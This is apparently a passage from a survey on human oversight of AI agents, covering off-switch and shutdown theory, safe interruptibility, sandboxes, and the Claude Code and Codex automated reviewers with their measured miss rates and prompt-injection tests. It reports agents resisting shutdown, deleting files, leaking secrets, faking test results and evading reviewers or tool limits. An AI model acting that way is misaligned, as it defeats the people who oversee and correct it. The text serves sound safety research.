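0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The table compares several reviewers. Acting at once is always worth 2.

| Reviewer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
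|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | 6.00 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4.00 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 60% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Approves 97% of everything at random | 97% | 97% | 1.94 |
| Approves 97% overall but refuses only bad actions | 100% | 92.5% | 2.30 |

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the last two rows show that an agent can't decide whether to wait from the approval rate alone. Waiting for a reviewer who approves at random doesn't help, because their refusals are unrelated to whether the action is bad. The other reviewer approves just as often and misses most of the bad actions, but every refusal stops a real mistake.

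If the reviewer catches a share d of bad actions and refuses a share f of good ones, the agent should defer when 4d > 6f. This applies the earlier test for whether a gate is worth having to this example, assuming the pause itself causes no loss. An agent that shares its user's aims therefore has reason to accept the gates that are worth having and avoid the others. Approval fatigue also gives the agent less reason to wait.

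Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more mistakes. Under this formula, the person is always more likely than not to refuse a harmful action. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so the formula is too generous to reviewers like them.

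Deferring to humans isn't always right, even for a well-meaning agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have access to an off switch. That seems sensible, but an agent could use the same reasoning to bypass a developer it considers incompetent.

### Confident and mistaken agents

The more confident an agent is, the less it gains by deferring to a person. If it is 99% sure that an action is worth +10 rather than −10, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with no uncertainty should defer only to a person who never makes a mistake. This is a problem because a confident agent can be wrong.

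Carey shows how a programming error can remove a system's reason to accept being shut down. In one of Carey's games, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows the risky action's value. In one case in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the system counts the −50 as +54. The faulty system then prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore occurs 5% of the time, and the average result is about −1 even if the person gives the best possible instructions.

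The theorem about deferring doesn't apply here because it assumes that the agent interprets the person's decisions correctly. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar objection. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn how. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better but still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about the goal, which is what its programmers got wrong.

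Carey then gives the system a hard-coded stop, which it obeys regardless of its own calculations. People can order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one, which raises the average result to 0.9. Like the enforced stops described earlier, this requires one small piece of software to work, whereas the theorem depends on the agent's whole model of what people want. But if the faulty system can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the stop, it takes that route and the losses return.

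An agent may also know something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that an agent with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, an agent may have checked that every old branch has a backup, while a developer who can't see this sensibly refuses to let it delete the branches. Better communication never lowers the best result the pair can achieve, but a limited amount of communication can lead the agent to defer less.

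Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. The game also assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting for the person's answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this as one of three assumptions behind the result, along with the person being rational and the game being played only once. If the agent loses more by waiting than the 4 points it gains in the branch example, it should go ahead even when the reviewer is perfect.

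### What a learner makes of interruptions

Agents can also learn to avoid interruption through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot has more incentive to stay indoors, even though people still want the boxes brought in. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

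Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms already do this and others don't. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

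- Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, and γ is the weight it gives to reward one step later. Q-learning uses the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

One of their examples shows the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. Suppose an agent can stay in room A for 0.9 points a step, or move between rooms A and B for 1 point a step, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Now suppose that at least half the time the agent is in room B, a person forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Moving is then worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and keeps the agent in room A, where the person doesn't interrupt it. Q-learning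 still arrives at 2, because it uses the value of the best action in room B, which is the same as before.

Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the amended version updates its estimate using an action drawn from the agent's normal behaviour instead of the one the person forced.

These guarantees hold only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every situation infinitely many times. The proof requires the stop button to fail occasionally so that the agent can explore that much. The failure rate can shrink towards zero, but few people would want an emergency stop that sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards. Their method keeps interruptions from distorting the agent's goal, but it does not correct a goal that was badly chosen.

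It is also unclear whether the method extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly and includes most reinforcement learning for language models. If a company trains a coding agent on real sessions and scores every interrupted run as a failure, the agent may learn to make interruptions rarer, either by doing better work or by making its work harder to follow.

### The shutdown problem

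In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues posed the problem, but Thornley's three theorems apply to a wider range of agents. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second theorem suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

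The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it expects someone to shut it down tonight, it should then be willing to give up today's 50 facts and spend the day preventing the shutdown to find 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. This is especially a problem for long tasks, which need an agent that works now for results later.

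Developers could train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because an agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training. For instance, it might still build a decoy button if its training never covered decoys. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has unusually much to gain from interfering.

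In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a good ten-step run to a bad ten-step run, but would have no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step one, and so no reason to give anything up for extra time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave roughly this way by penalising them for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They report that when language models could pay to influence when they were shut down, this training lowered the average probability that they would do so from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. These results are encouraging for an early test, but the training is still far from making shutdown dependable.

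*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that such agents sacrifice too much performance. In a simple game where an agent can press a button to gain time and collect more coins, an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. People often want an agent to take longer if it will do a better job.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving an agent the sole final goal of being shut down. If the agent ever gained control of its own off switch, it would shut itself down. The danger, as in the bottom row of the first table, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but they argue that this is less serious than it looks.

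### From ideal agents to language models

Thorstad also questions how much the theorems show about real agents. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, yet drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be bad, and the agent may care about respecting people's wishes. Thornley's theorems describe what the agent prefers before anyone has asked. Thorstad concludes that they don't show agents would resist an urgent request to stop before a catastrophe, unless we also assume the agents care little about what people want.

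This is a fair criticism of using the theorems as predictions. But Carey's faulty system also receives a clear request and ignores it. We can't tell from the theorems whether a particular agent is more like the dog or the faulty system, and its developers may not know either.

A second dispute is about how training carries over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, note that many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. They argue that if these goals are equally likely, an agent in an unfamiliar situation will probably have one that favours avoiding shutdown, because there are more ways to benefit from continuing than from stopping. Thorstad replies that the goals aren't equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never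 encountered one. Thorstad seems right about today's language models, which generalise far better, though not perfectly, than they would if all such goals were equally likely.

Language models may not be maximising any fixed goal. A model might stop when told to because it has learned to follow instructions, without weighing what it would lose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that training can make this deference stable if it rewards agents for deferring and penalises them for avoiding shutdown. However, developers also reward agents for finishing tasks, which could have the opposite effect. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that current models usually stop when told to, but that none does so in every situation.

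*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on permissions, gates and outside controls that don't need an agent's cooperation, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. This is good advice even if Thorstad is right about most agents, because the people who press stop can't be sure which kind of agent they have.

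## Human pauses alongside other safeguards

A person at an approval gate may know that a colleague still needs a branch, which no software could work out from the command. But people get tired, aren't always available, and sometimes approve commands without reading them. Restricted permissions can make an action impossible, undo can repair damage, logs can show what happened, and an automated reviewer can judge commands at any hour. Each of these safeguards removes the need for some human pauses, but not all.

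| Safeguard | What it does that a pause can't | Pauses it can replace | Pauses still worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions and sandboxes | Prevent an action even if nobody is paying attention | Prompts for work inside the boundary | Requests to cross the boundary |
| Undo and version history | Repair damage afterwards | Prompts for edits to local files | Anything that sends data out or reads a secret |
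| Logs | Show what the agent did | Few directly, but they show which prompts never catch anything | Any action that nobody can reverse |
| Automated review | Judges each action without getting tired | Most routine prompts | Decisions that depend on something only the user knows |

### Sandboxes and restricted permissions

A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. The agent can act within those limits without asking, and the harness involves a person only when an action would exceed them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, which left 720 to review.

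A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting project files they had permission to change and leaking passwords readable inside the sandbox. Other sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites or software builds. The harness then offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off.

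A prompt asking to run a command outside the sandbox can also be hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex commands that did hidden damage, Codex first tried each one inside its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run it outside. The pause was well timed, but the prompt showed only the command and not the files it would delete.

Restricting access is more dependable than blocking particular commands. An agent that can't use `rm` to delete a file can still delete it from a Python script. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could use the shell to get around limits on their other tools. In the branch example, an account that can't delete anything on the server would be safer than a rule against one deletion command. Boundaries also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do,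 and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again.

### Undo in place of approval

Being able to undo an action reduces the avoidable loss, so it can make a gate unnecessary. In the earlier cost example, a gate with a fresh reviewer was worth having with $10,000 at stake but not with $1,000. A backup that recovers nine-tenths of a $10,000 loss would leave only $1,000 at stake, so the gate would no longer be worth having.

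Recovery often fails, though. Of the damage with a clear outcome in reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, 31% was easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% was at least partly permanent. People probably post about bad losses more than small ones, so these shares overstate the problem. Version control systems such as Git don't cover files outside the project or files the user has set them to ignore, which often include passwords. The agent can also delete the version history.

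Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS avoids some of these problems by holding back file changes until the user accepts them, which moves approval from before the command runs to before the changes become permanent. The agent can't accept its own changes, and YoloFS refuses a request to read a secret if the user doesn't answer in time.

A later comparison suggests that agents shouldn't do the reviewing themselves. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, extended the YoloFS tests to 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With YoloFS, the agent reversed some changes in 66 runs, but 35% of all runs still ended in harm. That figure appears to leave out the user's final review, which might have caught many of the remaining harmful changes. On a separate benchmark that includes leaks, YoloFS did no better than having no approval (21.2% of tasks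 ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% without approval), partly because no one can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

### Logs

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the damage at once, but about 8% never did, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password.

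A log is useful only if it is accurate and somebody reads it. Auto mode blocks Claude Code from altering its own session records by default, so the agent can't easily hide what it did. Developers can also use logs to decide which approval gates to remove. If a developer has approved the same test command 500 times and never refused it, a standing rule allowing it would free their attention for other decisions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends analysing past review records before changing what the reviewer allows.

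### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines standing rules, version history and automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what happens to each action the agent proposes.

1. The harness checks the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule that names a command produces a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside very broad "allow" rules, such as one covering every Python command.
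2. Reading and searching need no review. Neither do edits inside the project folder, except to protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, which is a separate model that allows or blocks the action.
4. After a block, the agent gets a message and can try another way.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead.

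Step 2 allows edits freely because version control lets the user review and reverse them later. The classifier in step 3 works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

In the branch example, the agent could list the branches without a prompt, but Anthropic expects the classifier to block it from deleting those on the server, because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to reverse. The agent could then delete the local branches or ask the developer. If the developer had named the exact server branches to delete, the classifier would normally allow the deletion.

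The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and removed the outputs because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic put this material back, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions. Without it, however, the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the ID may have come from a search or the agent may have made it up.

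Some actions never get automatic approval. The classifier should always block attempts to send code or secrets to an untrusted destination, even if the user asked for them to be sent, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command manually. Tools that need the user's input always prompt the user.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. The classifier can't fully replace those pauses. It may block a dangerous guess about which branches to delete, but it won't detect a wrong guess about which report the user wanted.

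Returning control to the user is a weaker safeguard when nobody is there. In March 2026, Anthropic said that an unattended run would end once it reached the limit on blocks. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working instead of stopping. This lets an overnight job continue after a few false alarms, but it also lets a misdirected agent keep looking for a way around the block.

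### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic and outside researchers have measured auto mode's errors on very different sets of actions.

| Test | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
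| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 253 | Missed 81% of unauthorised actions |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

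Anthropic chose to accept some of these misses to reduce false blocks. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to about 0.4% of harmless actions but raised the miss rate to 17%.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, most of auto mode's blocks would be mistakes even if it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. In every 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who saw all 48 blocks would soon expect a false alarm. Auto mode sends them to the agent instead, so a false block usually means one more attempt. False blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

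The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agent on tasks with an unclear target or scope. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the underlying files to get the same effect. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the rest. Ji and colleagues emphasise that this was a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and moved it to a newer model, but it still doesn't review edits inside the project.

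Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after one round of strengthening. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

Another test that Anthropic commissioned used 72 planted-instruction attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards turned off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

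Testing against a fixed set of attacks also can't show how a system handles an attack designed for it. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks that worked against auto mode in three or four of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026).

Among production sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was rarer in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%). This comparison, which covered only accounts that allow the company to use their data, is also hard to interpret. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because of blocked attempts, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode had prevented no harm.

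### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews requests to act outside it, such as opening a blocked network connection or editing a file elsewhere on the computer. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's boundary stays the same and only the reviewer changes.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
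|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, actions covered by narrow "allow" rules | Anything the sandbox and rules already allow |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts resume | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the turn ends |
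| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |

The two miss rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, since real and synthetic actions may differ in difficulty. OpenAI's reviewer also sees tool outputs, while the other reviewer does not. This lets it check where a detail came from, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

In the sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Manual approval would have stopped Codex 720 times, so the reviewer cut stops by a factor of 240. The sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

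Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a scratch folder, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

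### What a second layer adds

In Anthropic's 1,053 trials, adding a human check to the automated reviewer would have helped little. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If d₁ is the first layer's catch rate and m is the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer catches, the combined catch rate is

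d₁ + (1 − d₁)·m

The combined catch rate here is 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052, or 89.6%. The testers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, refusing only 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. A second reviewer who caught 60% of auto mode's misses would have raised the total to 95.6%. Even a reviewer with an excellent overall record adds nothing if it fails on the same actions as the first.

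If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a person would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one harmful command that auto mode had missed. At the $0.25 per prompt assumed earlier, each catch would cost about $44,000, not counting the effects of fatigue from answering so many prompts.

The order of the layers also matters. If auto mode had passed the 937 commands it flagged for blocking to the testers for a final decision, only 137 of the 1,053 would have been stopped (13%), because the testers approved the other 800. A warning from the classifier might have made them more careful, but people in Yan's experiment still approved 46% of the overreach that a model had escalated to them. An automated block should therefore be hard to override. Claude Code lets the user retry a blocked action with manual approval. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer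 still checks it and can refuse again.

A second safeguard helps most when it has different information or works in a different way. A sandbox without network access stops a leak even if no reviewer recognises the command as dangerous. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer, Caper, that has information most reviewers lack. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network turned off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot.

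In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the command also dropped three tables. Nothing in the command showed this, and auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its model blocked the command. Across the 102 tasks with hidden damage, 63% ended in harm with auto mode and 7% when Caper replaced the classifier in the same software. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so the 63% may not match the product. Caper blocked only 1% to 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, so the improvement did not come from general caution. Without the report of effects, its model blocked 62% of these harmless tasks.

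Caper adds only about half a second to an allowed command, on top of the few seconds the model takes to decide. It covers only shell commands, and a malicious program could run harmlessly during the trial run and do damage later. It also can't try out an action whose whole effect is outside the sandbox, such as paying an invoice.

### Should automated review replace routine approval?

Anthropic and OpenAI think automated review should replace most human approval, with people handling the few cases that matter most. Their best argument is that frequent prompts lead users to give up on approval altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which has nearly the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues found similar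 rules inside OpenAI. Automated review replaces very little human judgement for these users.

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is more fundamental. An automated reviewer judges actions against the user's request, but requests are often vague, and no model can supply a fact the user never mentioned. This is a strong argument for letting users set boundaries and answer questions. It is a weaker argument for asking them to approve every shell command, since a user who knows the missing fact may still approve without thinking about it.

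They also object that using one model to judge another is circular, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer too. Anthropic partly addresses this by withholding tool outputs from the classifier, but the classifier still reads the project's instruction file, which a hostile project could presumably supply. Human reviewers can also be fooled, since an attacker can write a command that looks routine to them.

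Their last argument is that none of the 21 production systems they surveyed up to April 2026 relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Since then, Auto mode has become a default, and OpenAI reports that most of its staff's use of the Codex desktop app goes through Auto-review. Both products still keep rules and limits that users set, so industry practice now supports combining these with a model's judgment.

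Critics also worry that people who rarely review actions will be out of practice when they have to review serious ones, and that nobody will be responsible for what the automated reviewer allows. Anthropic tells users not to replace human review of sensitive operations with auto mode, so users must decide which operations are sensitive.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, but auto mode doesn't guarantee a pause for that review. It blocks production deployments by default, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a specific request from the user can clear the block. A developer who asks for a deployment in the morning may therefore get no prompt when the agent is ready to deploy in the afternoon, even if the tests look worse than expected. The defaults also change between versions. Auto mode once blocked direct pushes to a project's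 main branch and now usually allows them. A team that wants a person to look before each push or deployment can add an "ask" rule, which the classifier can't override. An instruction in the chat to wait for review is less dependable because compaction can remove it, as it did in Yue's case.

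## What laws and standards ask for

Developers and users have so far largely decided for themselves when an agent waits for a person and how people can stop it. The European Union will require some AI systems to allow human oversight, including a way to stop them, but not before December 2027. Singapore and the United States have published voluntary guidance written for agents. Neither the EU rules nor the guidance includes a numerical standard for how well oversight has to work, and some critics think requiring oversight could do more harm than good.

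### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which supplies the system, can build in oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or both.

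Paragraph 4 lists five things the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't mention agents, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's limits and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | Read a log of its actions and not just its own summary |
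| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Know that people tend to wave through the fiftieth prompt |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | See which files a command will delete |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuse an action or undo it |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Stop it without leaving half-finished changes |

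Clause 4(d) doesn't require a system to wait for approval. An agent that deletes branches without asking might comply if the developer can restore them. But a person can't reverse a sent email, so they can override that action only if the agent pauses for approval before sending. A provider might argue that the user was free not to use the agent for email, and the wording leaves some room for that argument.

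The stop in clause 4(e) must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This is closer to an orderly category 1 or 2 stop on an industrial machine than to cutting the power. An agent that stops with customer records split between two databases would arguably fail this requirement. The clause sets no time limit and doesn't mention subagents or background jobs, although a system has not really halted if its subagents are still deleting files.

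Clause 4(b) is the weakest of the three because it requires only awareness. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were, if anything, more likely to approve actions without close review. A provider could add a warning about automation bias to the manual without helping anyone catch more mistakes.

Regulators can rely more on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. The Commission must issue guidelines on several articles, including Article 14, and could use them to explain what effective oversight means. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guideline specifically on Article 14. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

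Only paragraph 5 requires a specific approval. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. If the two people's mistakes were independent, together they would stop 84% of false matches if each caught 60%, but only 26% if each caught 14%.

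### Which systems it covers and when

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. The reasons it gives include late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. Article 14 will now apply in two stages:

- From 2 December 2027, it covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
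- From 2 August 2028, it covers AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the rules start applying to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Coverage of existing agents may depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, since developers do this several times a year.

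Machinery, the field that stop categories come from, is now regulated separately. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk. The amendment includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that will assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't add agents to the high-risk category. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not the same agent tidying a code repository. It will therefore leave out many of the coding and email agents that have caused trouble so far.

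### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its guidance specifically for organisations that use agents. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, describes the first version, from January 2026, as a best-practice guide. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends approval for four kinds of action:

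- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the reviewer to write a justification before approving or refusing. If the reviewer can't be reached or the approval system fails, the action should not run.

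One of IMDA's case studies shows how few decisions may need a person. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. The case study shows that the arrangement is workable, but it gives no error rates for judging how safe it is.

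IMDA recommends having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline and matching the response to the severity of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review. A serious one might halt the agent until a person has looked at it, and a catastrophic one might mean terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. Halting on an alert helps with overnight runs because nobody has to be watching.

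IMDA also suggests auditing the reviewers. It warns that a low override rate, meaning that people reject or change few actions, may indicate rubber-stamping, and that very fast answers may indicate fatigue. These are reasonable warning signs but would make poor targets, since a careful reviewer also overrides very little when harmful actions are rare.

Changes over time may be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether harder cases take longer, and whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake. They also warn that reviewers may change their behavior just to score well on these measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick answers look bad can wait ten seconds before clicking.

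### US guidance

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It calls these agents "super intelligence" agents, but its definition would also fit an ordinary coding agent.

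A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The deletion of Yue's email would probably qualify. Actions caused by an attacker's planted instructions do not qualify, because they count as instructed under the document's definition.

Under the ten practices, organisations should build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, though the practices set no time limit for doing so. Organisations should test their controls before relying on them, run drills that cover response and recovery, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. Before letting an agent resume after an incident, they should verify and strengthen its containment. Software that automatically restarts interrupted tasks would work against this practice unless it recognised a deliberate stop. None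 of the ten practices is devoted to approving individual actions.

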